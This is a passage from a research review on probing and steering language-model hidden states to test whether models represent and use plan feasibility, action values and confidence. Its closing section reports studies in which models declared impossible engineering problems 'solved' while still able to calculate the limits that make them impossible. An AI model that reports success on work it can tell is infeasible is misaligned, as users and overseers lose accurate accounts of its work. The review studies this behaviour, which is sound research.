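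Question difficulty could also explain the probe's success. Kirin tested this on 1,164 new questions that all needed longer proofs. A baseline using token probabilities and six facts about each question, such as its number of rules, had an AUROC of 0.681, and the hidden states had 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the gain over the baseline was too uncertain to rule out zero.

Comparing two answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. The probe ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one in 74% of 73 pairs, and a word classifier did so in 75%. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the incorrect response reached its answer first, but only 52% of the time otherwise. The probe seems to have mainly detected that the model was about to answer too soon. On GSM8K, it was right 53% of the time, which is compatible with chance.

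An earlier version of the experiment had a more basic flaw. The probe could use everything before the final-answer line, but in 56% of responses the model had already stated the correct conclusion in its reasoning. The same difficulty arises with probes for unanswerable problems when the model has already written down its doubts.

### Random labels and new domains

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test for this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which tag belongs to which word. They define

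selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One extra layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One extra layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was hardly more accurate than the linear one on real tags but much better at learning meaningless ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task, with its meaningless tags, is an odd comparison because the ideal solution is a lookup table that stores each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for new words.

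Control tasks have a more serious gap for plans, because they don't reveal when a detector is relying on fluency. If researchers assigned "works" and "fails" at random, fluency would no longer predict the label, and the fluency detector's accuracy would fall from 90% to 50%, giving it a fairly high selectivity of 40 points. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that hidden states encode the property being tested, but that conclusion would be wrong here because the detector is only picking up fluency.

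Mutual information doesn't solve the problem either. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use it partly to avoid confusing what a probe has learned with what the model encodes. But in the example, fluency alone provides 0.53 of a possible 1 bit of information about whether a plan works, so a measurement without a probe would pick up the same misleading association.

Testing a probe in a new domain rules out some cues. A probe trained on Blocksworld and tested on Logistics can't rely on the word "stack". It can still rely on clumsy phrasing if the same program corrupted the plans in both domains, so the test is more informative if the new domain lacks the suspected cue or reverses it. If the probe fails to transfer, the model may still represent feasibility, but along a different direction in each domain, as seems to happen with success on trivia and mathematics questions.

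### Grammar is distinct from probability

The most direct control for fluency is the probability the model gives to the text. Emami and colleagues' probes separated legal from illegal actions even where token probabilities did not. Research on language has made similar comparisons in more depth, starting with whether a sentence is grammatical.

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) found that low probability is not a reliable sign of bad grammar in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. Models assigned even lower probabilities to sentences with odd meanings than to ungrammatical ones. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether hidden states distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences more clearly than probabilities do in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*.

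They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made faulty versions by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained linear probes to separate the originals from the faulty versions in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Then they tested the probes on collections of sentences with much subtler errors, which linguists use to study grammar.

The probes beat average log probability on all three English collections. They also transferred to other languages. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe trained on English had an AUROC of 0.83 on Swedish, compared with 0.66 for probability. But probability did better than the probes on pairs of grammatical sentences that differed only in how plausible their meaning was.

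That reversal is strong evidence, because a probe that only detected probable text should have done about as well as probability itself on both tests. The rank correlations between probe scores and log probability were also modest, between 0.09 and 0.47. But another linear probe on the hidden states could explain 51% to 68% of the variation in probability, so both signals were present, and the training data determined which one a probe detected.

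Researchers could do the same with plans by training a probe on artificially corrupted plans and testing it on models' own mistakes. They would also need a set of feasible plans that differ only in fluency. A good feasibility probe should be bad at predicting which of these plans is more fluent.

### Improbable and impossible events

Studies of everyday events are closer to this question than studies of grammar, because feasibility depends on what can happen. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give possible events a higher probability than impossible ones. Their sentences separate possibility from two cues that often accompany it: how typical the event is and how closely a word is related to its context.

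| "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ..." | Possible | Typical | Related word |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| guest | Yes | No | No |
| medication | No | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No | No |

Models generally gave "doctor" a higher probability than "stamp", a comparison in which all the cues agree. When the choice was between "guest" and "medication", every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Larger models did no better. In a separate series of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy on this second comparison never rose above chance during training.

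Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the distinction in hidden states. They used sentences about events that were probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or yesterday. For each pair of categories, they averaged the hidden states at the full stop within each category and subtracted one average from the other. They used the resulting directions to rank pairs of sentences from other collections.

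In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions matched or outperformed sentence probability for every pair of categories tested. They also worked on pairs designed to mislead, such as those with "guest" and "medication", where sentence probability was systematically wrong. Results were mixed in smaller models.

The researchers also trained two simple predictors of whether people would call an event possible, one using three of the directions in Gemma-2-9B and the other using sentence probability. The two predictors gave very different results on some examples.

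| Event | People who said "possible" | Predicted from directions | Predicted from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

So hidden states can contain information about whether an event is possible, even when the sentence's probability obscures it. But *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that probability does distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones.

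The direction from improbable to impossible matters most for plans but is the hardest to interpret. It emerged last during training, and positions along it correlated with how likely people thought an event was, how easily they could imagine it, whether the sentence made sense and how grammatical it was. In a preliminary steering test, adding the directions made models write stranger continuations, such as feeding a child with "a new song". The only comparison was with no steering, so some of the strangeness may come from general disruption to the model.

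These events also differ from the steps of a plan. A model can recognise from general knowledge that nobody can clean a cloud, whatever happened earlier. But whether someone can pick up block B depends on where block A is now. A direction for impossible events might therefore not distinguish valid steps from invalid ones.

### When plausibility affects judgments of validity

Logical arguments come closer to plans, because whether a conclusion follows depends on the premises before it. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) varied validity and plausibility independently across 1,280 short arguments. Some were valid but had false conclusions, such as "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats", while others were invalid but had true conclusions.

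Qwen2.5-32B judged validity well only when the two properties agreed.

| Accuracy without written reasoning | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 68% | 98% |

Written reasoning raised both low figures, to 93% for valid arguments with implausible conclusions and 87% for invalid ones with plausible conclusions.

The researchers then computed a direction for validity and another for plausibility from the model's hidden states just before it answered. In the two models they examined most closely, the cosine between these directions was 0.48 to 0.64, while the cosines between the validity direction and those for two unrelated properties were between −0.17 and 0.13. Steering along the plausibility direction changed the model's judgments of validity, and vice versa, which suggests that the overlap is not just an artifact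 of the probes.

Grouping the arguments by the model's answers instead of the correct ones may exaggerate the overlap between the validity and plausibility directions. Without written reasoning, about two thirds of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with just over a third of those it called invalid. Subtracting the averages of these groups would put some plausibility into the validity direction even if the model represented the two separately. This can't be the whole explanation, because the overlap was about as large with written reasoning, when the groups were much more balanced. Directions built from the correct answers would give a cleaner measurement.

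Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced the bias. They subtracted the average hidden state in the plausibility task from the average in the validity task and added a scaled version of the difference to one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the average gap in accuracy between cases where validity and plausibility agreed and cases where they conflicted fell from 35 percentage points to 7, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

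If feasibility and fluency overlap in the same way, a probe could detect real feasibility and still score fluent plans too high. It would beat chance on the reversed data in the first example but do worse than on ordinary data.

### The same puzzles with unfamiliar names

A probe unaffected by fluency might still depend on the model's familiarity with the problem. Blocksworld has been a standard example for decades, so a model may have seen similar puzzles and their solutions many times. Renaming the facts and actions, as in Mystery Blocksworld, removes familiar words without changing the puzzle.

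In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld puzzles with meaningless ones. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B the full rules each time and checked every plan with a simulator.

| Names replaced | Working plans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 52–80% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 47–76% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 33–63% |
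| 75% | 37.5% | 24–53% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 26–55% |

The model solved 27 of 40 puzzles with the original names and 16 with all the names replaced. It never declined to answer. The additional failures came from badly formed actions and actions whose preconditions did not hold. With so few puzzles, the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

These experiments tested only the model's plans, but they suggest a test for probes. Renaming lowers the model's chance of success without changing which steps are valid or whether the puzzle can be solved. A probe for solvability should therefore give both versions of a puzzle the same score, while a probe for the chance of success should give the renamed version a lower one.

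If a validity probe trained on ordinary Blocksworld still worked on renamed puzzles, that would be strong evidence that it doesn't depend on familiar words. If it failed, the probe might have relied on those words, or the model might no longer be working out which steps are allowed. Training a new probe on renamed puzzles would help distinguish these two explanations.

Debnath and colleagues also show that simple counts can predict a puzzle's difficulty. Across three domains, the number of unmet goal conditions had an average rank correlation of 0.80 with the length of the shortest plan. A standard planning estimate that ignores the facts an action makes false had a correlation of 0.93. A probe for difficulty should therefore predict it better than a count of goal conditions does, as well as better than a count of words.

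### A crossed experiment for plans

An experiment on plans could combine these controls. The simplest version needs two starting situations, two plans and one goal, which is to have both A and B on the table.

| Starting situation | "Unstack A from B, put down A" | "Unstack B from A, put down B" |
|---|---|---|
| A on B | Works | Fails |
| B on A | Fails | Works |

Each plan works in one situation and fails in the other, and each situation has one plan that works and one that fails. The plans have the same length and style. By the earlier argument about weighted sums, a classifier that only adds separate evidence from the situation and the plan can't tell which combinations work, so its AUROC on these four cases would be exactly 0.5.

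Researchers could then write every case in both natural and clumsy language, and with both familiar and invented names. They would train one probe on data where working plans usually have the natural wording, and test it on data where failing plans usually do. They would train another on balanced data and test it on new kinds of puzzles, keeping all versions of each puzzle together in either the training or the test data. The set should also include plans that miss the goal even though every step is legal, since the four basic cases test only whether the first step is allowed.

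Fluency is better measured by the probability a model assigns to each plan without seeing the starting situation. When the model sees the full prompt, it may assign a low probability to an illegal step because it recognises that the step is illegal. Choosing only plans with equal probabilities in the full prompt could therefore remove part of the signal researchers are looking for. In the basic design, working and failing cases use the same plans, so that probability without the starting situation is automatically equal.

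Reversing the pairing would show whether the probe detects fluency, feasibility or a mixture of the two. Its accuracy would fall below chance if it detected only fluency, and stay the same if it detected only feasibility. A mixture, like the overlap between validity and plausibility, would lower accuracy, but not necessarily below chance.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment for plans. Bertolazzi and colleagues varied the corresponding properties independently in logical arguments, and Debnath and colleagues changed the names in planning puzzles but didn't examine the models' hidden states. The closest study of plans is by Emami and colleagues, but they didn't vary wording independently of validity, and their models had been fine-tuned on the same kinds of puzzles.

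## Do models use what they represent when they choose an action?

A probe could pass every control for wording and still detect information that doesn't affect the model's choices. Only interventions on the hidden states can show whether the model uses that information.

### What a causal test has to show

An edit to the representation should shift the model's choice in the predicted direction, which a random edit of the same size should not do. A larger edit should have a stronger effect. The researcher also has to measure a choice that the represented information could plausibly affect.

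| Information | Choice that should change if the model uses it |
|---|---|
| Step validity | Whether it takes a particular step |
| Action value | Which of several allowed actions it takes |
| Chance of success | Whether it answers, asks for help or keeps working |
| Solvability | Whether it looks for a plan or rejects the goal |

In small networks, some results come close to this standard. Editing Othello-GPT's internal board changed its moves to match, and when Feng and colleagues blocked the information their path-finding network needed, it stopped flagging illegal steps. Results in larger models are less consistent. Ma and Rui's patching at the newline redirected rhymes in only one of 14 models. Xiros and colleagues' steering changed abstention only in Qwen models, and Xu and colleagues' ablation of value neurons may have done general damage.

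### Why the best probe can be a poor lever

Steering along a probe's direction can fail even if the model uses the information. Suppose a hidden state contains just two numbers:

h₁ = v + n

h₂ = n

Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, h₁ = v + n and h₂ = n, where v is the value of an action and n is unrelated variation, such as an effect of the text's length. A probe can recover v perfectly by computing h₁ − h₂, so its direction is (1, −1). Suppose also that the next layer adds the two numbers and favours the action when the sum, v + 2n, is high. That layer uses v, though noisily. Steering along the probe's direction adds α to h₁ and subtracts α from h₂, which raises the probe's reading by 2α but leaves the sum, and so the model's choice, unchanged. Adding α to h₁ alone, which is how the hidden state changes when v rises by α, would raise the sum.

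Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a range of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average hidden states of two classes, such as true and false answers, Σ describes how hidden states vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the direction corrects for unrelated variation, as a good probe should. With a very large λ, it is just Δμ. The researchers compared all directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally.

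The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ, but directions closer to Δμ worked better for steering. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe's direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with Δμ, although for sentiment the two worked about equally well. Steering with a probe's weights can therefore succeed, but a failure is weak evidence that the model ignores the information.

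The effect of an edit also depends on the surrounding text. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) describes the effect of a small edit as the product of three factors: how strongly the rest of the network responds to movement in the edit's direction, how much the current text allows the concept's probability to rise, and whether the movement pushes towards the concept or away from it. If any factor is near zero, so is the effect. In experiments on four models, edits that kept the text fluent gave about 94.5% of the added probability to tokens that were already among the most probable 2.5%. An edit might therefore fail to make a model choose a good action that it had hardly been considering. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions that the network responds to strongly, steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and detection accuracy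 fell by only 3%.

### Action values in a grid and a shop

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan et al., 2026) is the most direct study of whether agents act on what they represent. It tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B in two environments.

In the first, an agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid. It observes only the four neighbouring squares, but the prompt lists everything it has observed so far. The agents often went back and forth between the same squares. Qwen2.5-7B did this in 81.2% of its runs and reached the goal in 12.6%. The other two models reached the goal in 54.6% and 58.1% of runs.

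The second environment is WebShop, the simulated shop described earlier. The agent has 15 steps to search, click on products and buy one. Its reward, between 0 and 1, depends on how well the purchase fits the request.

Luo and colleagues estimated action values differently in each. In the grid, the value of a move is the negative of the distance that remains afterwards:

V(s, a) = −(length of the shortest route to the goal after move a)

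The route avoids known obstacles and treats unexplored squares as free. Its length is the distance a planner would compute, not a prediction of how the model will do, and a cautious detour around an unexplored square counts as a mistake.

In the shop, the value is the average final reward R when the agent clicks on product a and the model then continues as usual:

Q(s, a) = E[R | situation s, click a, the same model afterwards]

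The researchers estimated each product's average reward from 40 continuations. If a product earns a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.08, so the labels for products with similar average rewards are unreliable.

The linear probes were trained on hidden states from the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning or action. The grid probe predicted the values of all four moves, and the shop probe predicted which of two products had the higher value.

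### Right readings and wrong choices

The probes identified the better action much more often than the models chose it.

| Environment and model | Both right | Only probe right | Only model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
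| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

Luo and colleagues call this value-policy dissociation. The size of the gap depends partly on which decisions they counted. A looping agent faces the same choice repeatedly, so one persistent mistake in the grid may count many times.

In the shop, the models chose the better product 49% to 55% of the time, about what chance would give. That suggests they made little use of value in these choices. But the experiment included only decisions where the model clicked on at least two different products across 48 samples of its action, so the model was already undecided. On a page with ten products, it might have used information about value to reject eight and then picked between the last two more or less at random.

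As in Huang and colleagues' comparison, the probe also had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples, so it may have extracted a ranking that the model never made.

### An evaluation or just a map

The grid probe might be calculating values itself from the model's representation of the map, even if the model never compared its moves. Another linear probe identified which squares were free, blocked or unexplored, and got all 25 right in 72% to 80% of cases.

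Luo and colleagues used a simple baseline to test for one shortcut. The Manhattan distance between two squares is the number of steps between them if nothing is in the way:

|x − x_goal| + |y − y_goal|

In one run, the agent stands at (1, 1), the goal is at (1, 4), and the agent has just found an obstacle at (1, 2).

| Move | Next square | Manhattan distance to goal | Shortest route on the known map |
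|---|---|---|---|
| Up | (1, 2) | 2 | Blocked |
| Left | (0, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| Right | (2, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| Down | (1, 0) | 4 | 6 |

The Manhattan baseline ranks the blocked move highest and doesn't rank moving down below stepping aside. To test whether the hidden states reflect detours, the researchers trained a probe to predict each square's distance to the goal. Where known obstacles lengthen the route, the probe predicted the distance much better than the baseline did.

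The hidden states therefore contain more than the coordinates of the agent and the goal. But the baseline is always wrong by at least two steps on those squares, because all routes between two given squares have an even length or all have an odd one, so a detour adds at least two steps. A probe that had learned only that obstacles usually add a couple of steps would beat the baseline.

The earlier argument about weighted sums provides better evidence. An obstacle above the agent matters if the goal is also above it, but may not matter if the goal is to the right. A linear probe can't capture this by adding separate contributions for the obstacle and the goal. Since the probes found the best move in about 98% or more of grid decisions, the network had probably already combined the two. To check this, researchers could train the same kind of probe on the written map, coded as numbers, and on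 a network with random weights.

Even a full set of route distances wouldn't show that the model had evaluated its moves. The probe recovered distances for squares all over the grid, including many the agent couldn't reach in one move. That looks more like spatial knowledge the model could use to evaluate its moves than a comparison of the four moves.

In the shop, the baseline ranked products by how many distinctive words they shared with the request. It was strong because much of shopping is matching a description. A probe could also do well there by detecting a good match, without any information about the clicks that would follow.

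### Learning how value changes the hidden state

Luo and colleagues then tried to change the models' choices. They steered with the probe and also used a method they call Natural Value Transport, which learns how hidden states change when action values change.

For the grid, they wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one square was free in one and blocked in the other. They recorded the change in hidden state, Δh, and the change in the four decoded distances, Δv. For the shop, they compared two products on the same page, using the difference in their estimated rewards and in the hidden states at their names. They then fitted a matrix B that minimises

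Σ w‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²

where w weights the examples and λ keeps B from becoming too large. To favour one action over another, they chose a change in value, δv, and added αBδv to the hidden state. In the two-number example, this method would learn to change h₁ alone.

They measured how much each unit of α raised the log probability of the action the probe preferred, relative to the alternative. There were four comparisons:

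- the edit implied by the probe itself, which is often small;
- an edit in the probe's direction, as large as the learned one;
- an edit of that size from a scrambled version of the method;
- a random edit of that size.

The probe's own edit had little effect at any layer. Scaling it to the size of the learned edit helped at some layers, but not consistently across tasks. The learned edit worked more consistently, especially in later layers, and neither the scrambled nor the random edits reproduced this pattern.

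These controls show that the direction matters, but not that it carries information about value. In the grid, the paired prompts differ in whether a square is blocked. The learned edit might therefore make the model act as if an obstacle were in the way, which would also lead it to choose a different move. The scrambled edit doesn't rule this out, because scrambling destroys information about both obstacles and value. A better control would use paired prompts in which the obstacles differ but the best move is the same.

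### Steering an agent while it acts

In a final experiment, as the agent acted, the probe identified the better action at each eligible decision and the learned edit pushed the model towards it.

| Environment and model | Runs | Without edits | With edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid success, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 14% | 30% |
| Grid success, GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 58% | 64% |
| Grid success, Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 59% | 68% |
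| Shop reward, Qwen2.5-7B | 671 | 0.473 | 0.501 |
| Shop reward, GPT-OSS-20B | 503 | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| Shop reward, Qwen2.5-32B | 454 | 0.358 | 0.452 |

The largest gain in the shop, from 0.358 to 0.452, was on only the 454 of 1,502 shopping tasks in which the 32B model had to choose between products. The researchers fitted the probe and the edit on other tasks, so this is a held-out test. The unedited model averaged 0.293 on all 1,502 tasks, and that average would rise by about 0.03 if the edits didn't change results on the remaining tasks.

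In the grid task, a program also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the grid with the valid move the probe rated highest, so steering may not account for all of the improvement. The baseline was also a model with no edit. Almost any disturbance might help an agent stuck in a loop, and testing a random edit of the same size would show how much disturbance alone helps.

The gains still suggest that the models could have chosen better with information already in their hidden states. The title *Represented but Not Used* overstates this evidence, because a model can use a signal but give it too little weight. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a similar shortfall without editing anything. Models in strategic games earned less than they would have by responding optimally to either the beliefs decoded from them or the beliefs they stated. Because the shortfall also appeared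 with stated beliefs, a badly chosen probe can't be the whole explanation.

### Decisions that depend on written reasoning

In a reasoning model, the text written so far may influence the next action more than any one hidden state does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B in a 9 × 9 grid where the agent must fetch a key before it can pass through a locked door. The paper estimated how far each action fell short of the best one, given the agent's decoded beliefs about its situation and the preferences inferred from its choices. This shortfall dropped from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, even though the agent's location had become harder to decode. The shortfall is a rough estimate, because the inferred preferences predicted only 29% of new actions before reasoning and 45% afterwards.

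Changing the text had a large effect. When the researchers inserted the claim that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to that choice in every case where it had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. Inserting a neutral sentence changed the action in 9.6% of cases.

Editing hidden states at the last 12 reasoning tokens had much less effect. Steering produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction, and replacing the hidden states at all 12 tokens produced it in 20.8%. But these tokens were a doubtful target, because Okcu and colleagues chose them after a probe could read how decided the model was, which is different from which action it favoured. They caution that the result doesn't rule out the model using the information.

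They also describe three cases in which the agent walked into a wall even though the model, when asked separately, correctly answered that the way was blocked. These are too few to show how common this is, but they are clear examples of a model failing to act on information about whether a step is valid.

### Making a model "believe" it will succeed

*Confidence is Not Competence* (Sanyal, Pandey et al., 2025) tested whether Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B use an estimate of their own chance of success. The paper calls this estimate a "solvability belief".

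The researchers began with 3,000 mathematics problems, labelled by whether the model had solved them. They removed simple formats such as true-or-false questions, balanced the topics and matched the lengths. This left 423 solved and 423 unsolved problems, with both groups averaging about 83 tokens. A linear probe on the last prompt token predicted success with 74.4% accuracy, and more complex probes did hardly any better. Length can't explain this result, but other features of the wording might. The researchers don't report a text-only baseline, which would test this.

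They then changed the hidden state at the last prompt token, in the layer where the probe worked best. They added the probe's weights for problems the model usually failed and subtracted them for problems it usually solved. The tests also covered logic puzzles, programming and planning puzzles.

| Problems | Steered towards | Probe's predicted chance of success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | Success | 0.04 → 0.97 | 8.4% → 8.4% |
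| Logic puzzles | Success | 0.11 → 0.95 | 12.6% → 12.8% |
| Programming | Success | 0.08 → 0.96 | 10.9% → 10.8% |
| Planning | Success | 0.15 → 0.94 | 13.1% → 13.1% |
| Hard mathematics | Failure | 0.94 → 0.05 | 91.3% → 91.2% |
| Logic puzzles | Failure | 0.91 → 0.08 | 89.5% → 89.7% |
| Programming | Failure | 0.95 → 0.06 | 93.1% → 93.0% |
| Planning | Failure | 0.89 → 0.11 | 90.4% → 90.4% |

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that a model contains two systems: an assessor, which judges the problem before the answer begins, and an executor, which produces the solution and ignores the judgement. They support this with the participation ratio, a measure of how many directions a set of hidden states effectively varies along:

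PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero elsewhere, the ratio is 10. It was 34 to 44 for hidden states before the answer and 16 to 18 during the reasoning. Hidden states also switched abruptly from one set of directions to the other at the first token of the answer. The researchers argue that a small push in the more complex space can't control the simpler process that follows.

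### Weaker readings of the same result

The geometry doesn't establish that the two stages are separate. The sum of forty independent numbers varies along only one dimension, yet changing any of the forty changes the sum. An abrupt switch at the start of the answer is also unsurprising, since the model stops reading the question and starts writing a solution at that point.

The steering result has simpler explanations too. Moving the probe's prediction from 0.04 to 0.97 doesn't show that the researchers changed the model's estimate. Adding αd to a hidden state h always changes the probe's score by a fixed amount:

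d·(h + αd) + b = (d·h + b) + α‖d‖²

A suitable α can therefore produce any prediction, whether or not later layers respond. As Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness, a probe's weights can be a poor steering direction. The edit also affected only one token in one layer, and the model could still attend to the rest of the problem. Accuracy barely changed in any test, possibly because the edit hardly affected the text. Reporting how many answers changed would show whether that was the case.

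It would also show whether gains and losses had cancelled out. *ChainSearch* (2026), which studies steering on an artificial arithmetic task, found that edits corrected some answers and spoiled others without consistently improving accuracy. The edits also changed the length of the model's output and how often it backtracked.

Accuracy may be the wrong outcome to measure, because raising a model's estimate of its chance of success doesn't give it a method for solving the problem. If the model uses the estimate, we would expect it to affect whether the model attempts an answer, or how long it works before giving one.

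In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and an option to abstain. Steering the model from low to high confidence reduced abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so someone who measured only that accuracy might have concluded that the confidence signal had little effect.

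Their result is ambiguous evidence about confidence, though. They built the steering direction by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which it preferred one only slightly, so the direction may act partly on the preference for abstaining itself. They also attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of abstaining, which is nearly the same as the outcome they want to explain.

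Evidence on how long models work is mixed. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), steering towards confidence shortened responses by 8.4% to 20.0% but lowered accuracy on harder problems, apparently because the model stopped checking its work too soon. Waiting until the model had written 5,000 tokens before steering avoided most of the loss in accuracy but shortened responses less.

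By contrast, *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports evidence that a model doesn't use its representation of difficulty. The experiments steered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B along a probe's direction for difficulty while it reasoned about programming problems. The average length of its reasoning changed by no more than about 5% at any steering strength, as with random directions. This is better evidence that the model doesn't use the signal than unchanged accuracy would be, because a model that registered a problem as harder might be expected to reason about it for longer. However, the result covers one model and again relies on a probe's weights.

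For plans, a more informative test would keep Sanyal and colleagues' planning puzzles but give the model a decision to make. It could write a plan itself, hand the puzzle to planning software for a small penalty, or reject the goal as impossible. Researchers could then steer the model with the difference between its average hidden states on puzzles it solved and puzzles it failed, and compare the effect with that of random edits of the same size. If lowering the model's estimate of its own success made it hand more puzzles to the software, the model would be using that estimate, even if the plans it wrote itself were no better or worse. If the model instead began rejecting solvable goals, the direction would combine the model's own chance of success with whether a solution exists.

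## When do models report success on plans they can tell are impossible?

Developers don't give outsiders access to the hidden states of the strongest models, so outside researchers can only send those models text and read the replies. To find out what a model can detect about a problem, they ask it a separate question about the problem and compare the answer with what the model reports when it does the whole task.

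### What a separate question can show

Suppose a user gives a model the goal "A on B and B on A" in two separate conversations. In one, the user asks for a plan, and the model writes one and reports that it works. In the other, the user asks only whether any plan can reach the goal, and the model correctly says no. This report gap shows that the model can judge the goal when asked, but not that it did so while writing the plan, since the question itself may have prompted the judgement. There is stronger evidence that the model judged the goal while planning if the judgement appears in the same reply as the plan, for example in a note that the two conditions conflict.

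Xiros and colleagues, using knowledge and verbalization probes, and Huang and colleagues, comparing probes with verdicts, looked for the judgement inside the model. Researchers can instead ask the model in a separate question whether the plan would work. This is less direct, but a correct "no" has to come from the model itself, because no trained classifier is involved.

### Beams past collapse and disks past bursting

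In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 12 models on engineering problems in 4,860 calls. Each problem describes one of two short sequences of operations. In one, someone loads a steel beam to a stated level and then removes the loads. In the other, someone spins a turbine disk above its normal speed, stops it and puts it into service. If the beam would collapse before reaching the stated load, or the disk would burst before reaching the stated speed, the first operation is impossible. The plan is then infeasible, and any figures for what happens afterwards describe a situation that can't exist.

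Two independent programs calculated each limit, so the researchers could choose how far a design went beyond it:

m = (stated load or speed / limit) − 1

One beam, for example, collapses at 1.701 times its reference loads, but the problem requires 2.211 times those loads, which is 30% above the collapse load (m = 0.30).

Each beam problem requires four quantities. Three, including the load at which the beam first yields, don't depend on the stated load. The fourth is the bending moment left at the middle support after unloading, which has no valid value if the beam has collapsed. The model gives its answers with a single status, "solved" or "cannot solve". Yang and Wang told the model to choose "cannot solve" if it couldn't give a valid answer, but didn't warn it that some designs are impossible. They counted a reply as a rejection if the model reported "cannot solve" or withheld a required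 answer. In separate calls, they asked for the limit alone.

| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Valid beams solved | Impossible disks rejected | Limits calculated precisely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20/20 | 20/20 | 18/18 | 10/10 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20/20 | 20/20 | 18/18 | 9/10 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15/20 | 20/20 | 17/18 | 10/10 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7/20 | 14/20 | 12/18 | 10/10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2/20 | 20/20 | 17/18 | 10/10 |
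| Opus 5 | 1/20 | 20/20 | 9/18 | 10/10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0/20 | 19/20 | 5/18 | 9/10 |

Anthropic's Opus 5 solved every valid beam problem but rejected only one impossible one. Poor arithmetic can't explain this, because Opus 5 failed to reject beams that were 10% to 30% past collapse. Even the least precise model had a median error in the limit of 0.014%, about 700 times smaller than a 10% violation. Failures on smaller violations are harder to interpret because the problems didn't say the figures were exact. A model that treated them as rounded could reasonably regard a beam 1% past collapse as feasible.

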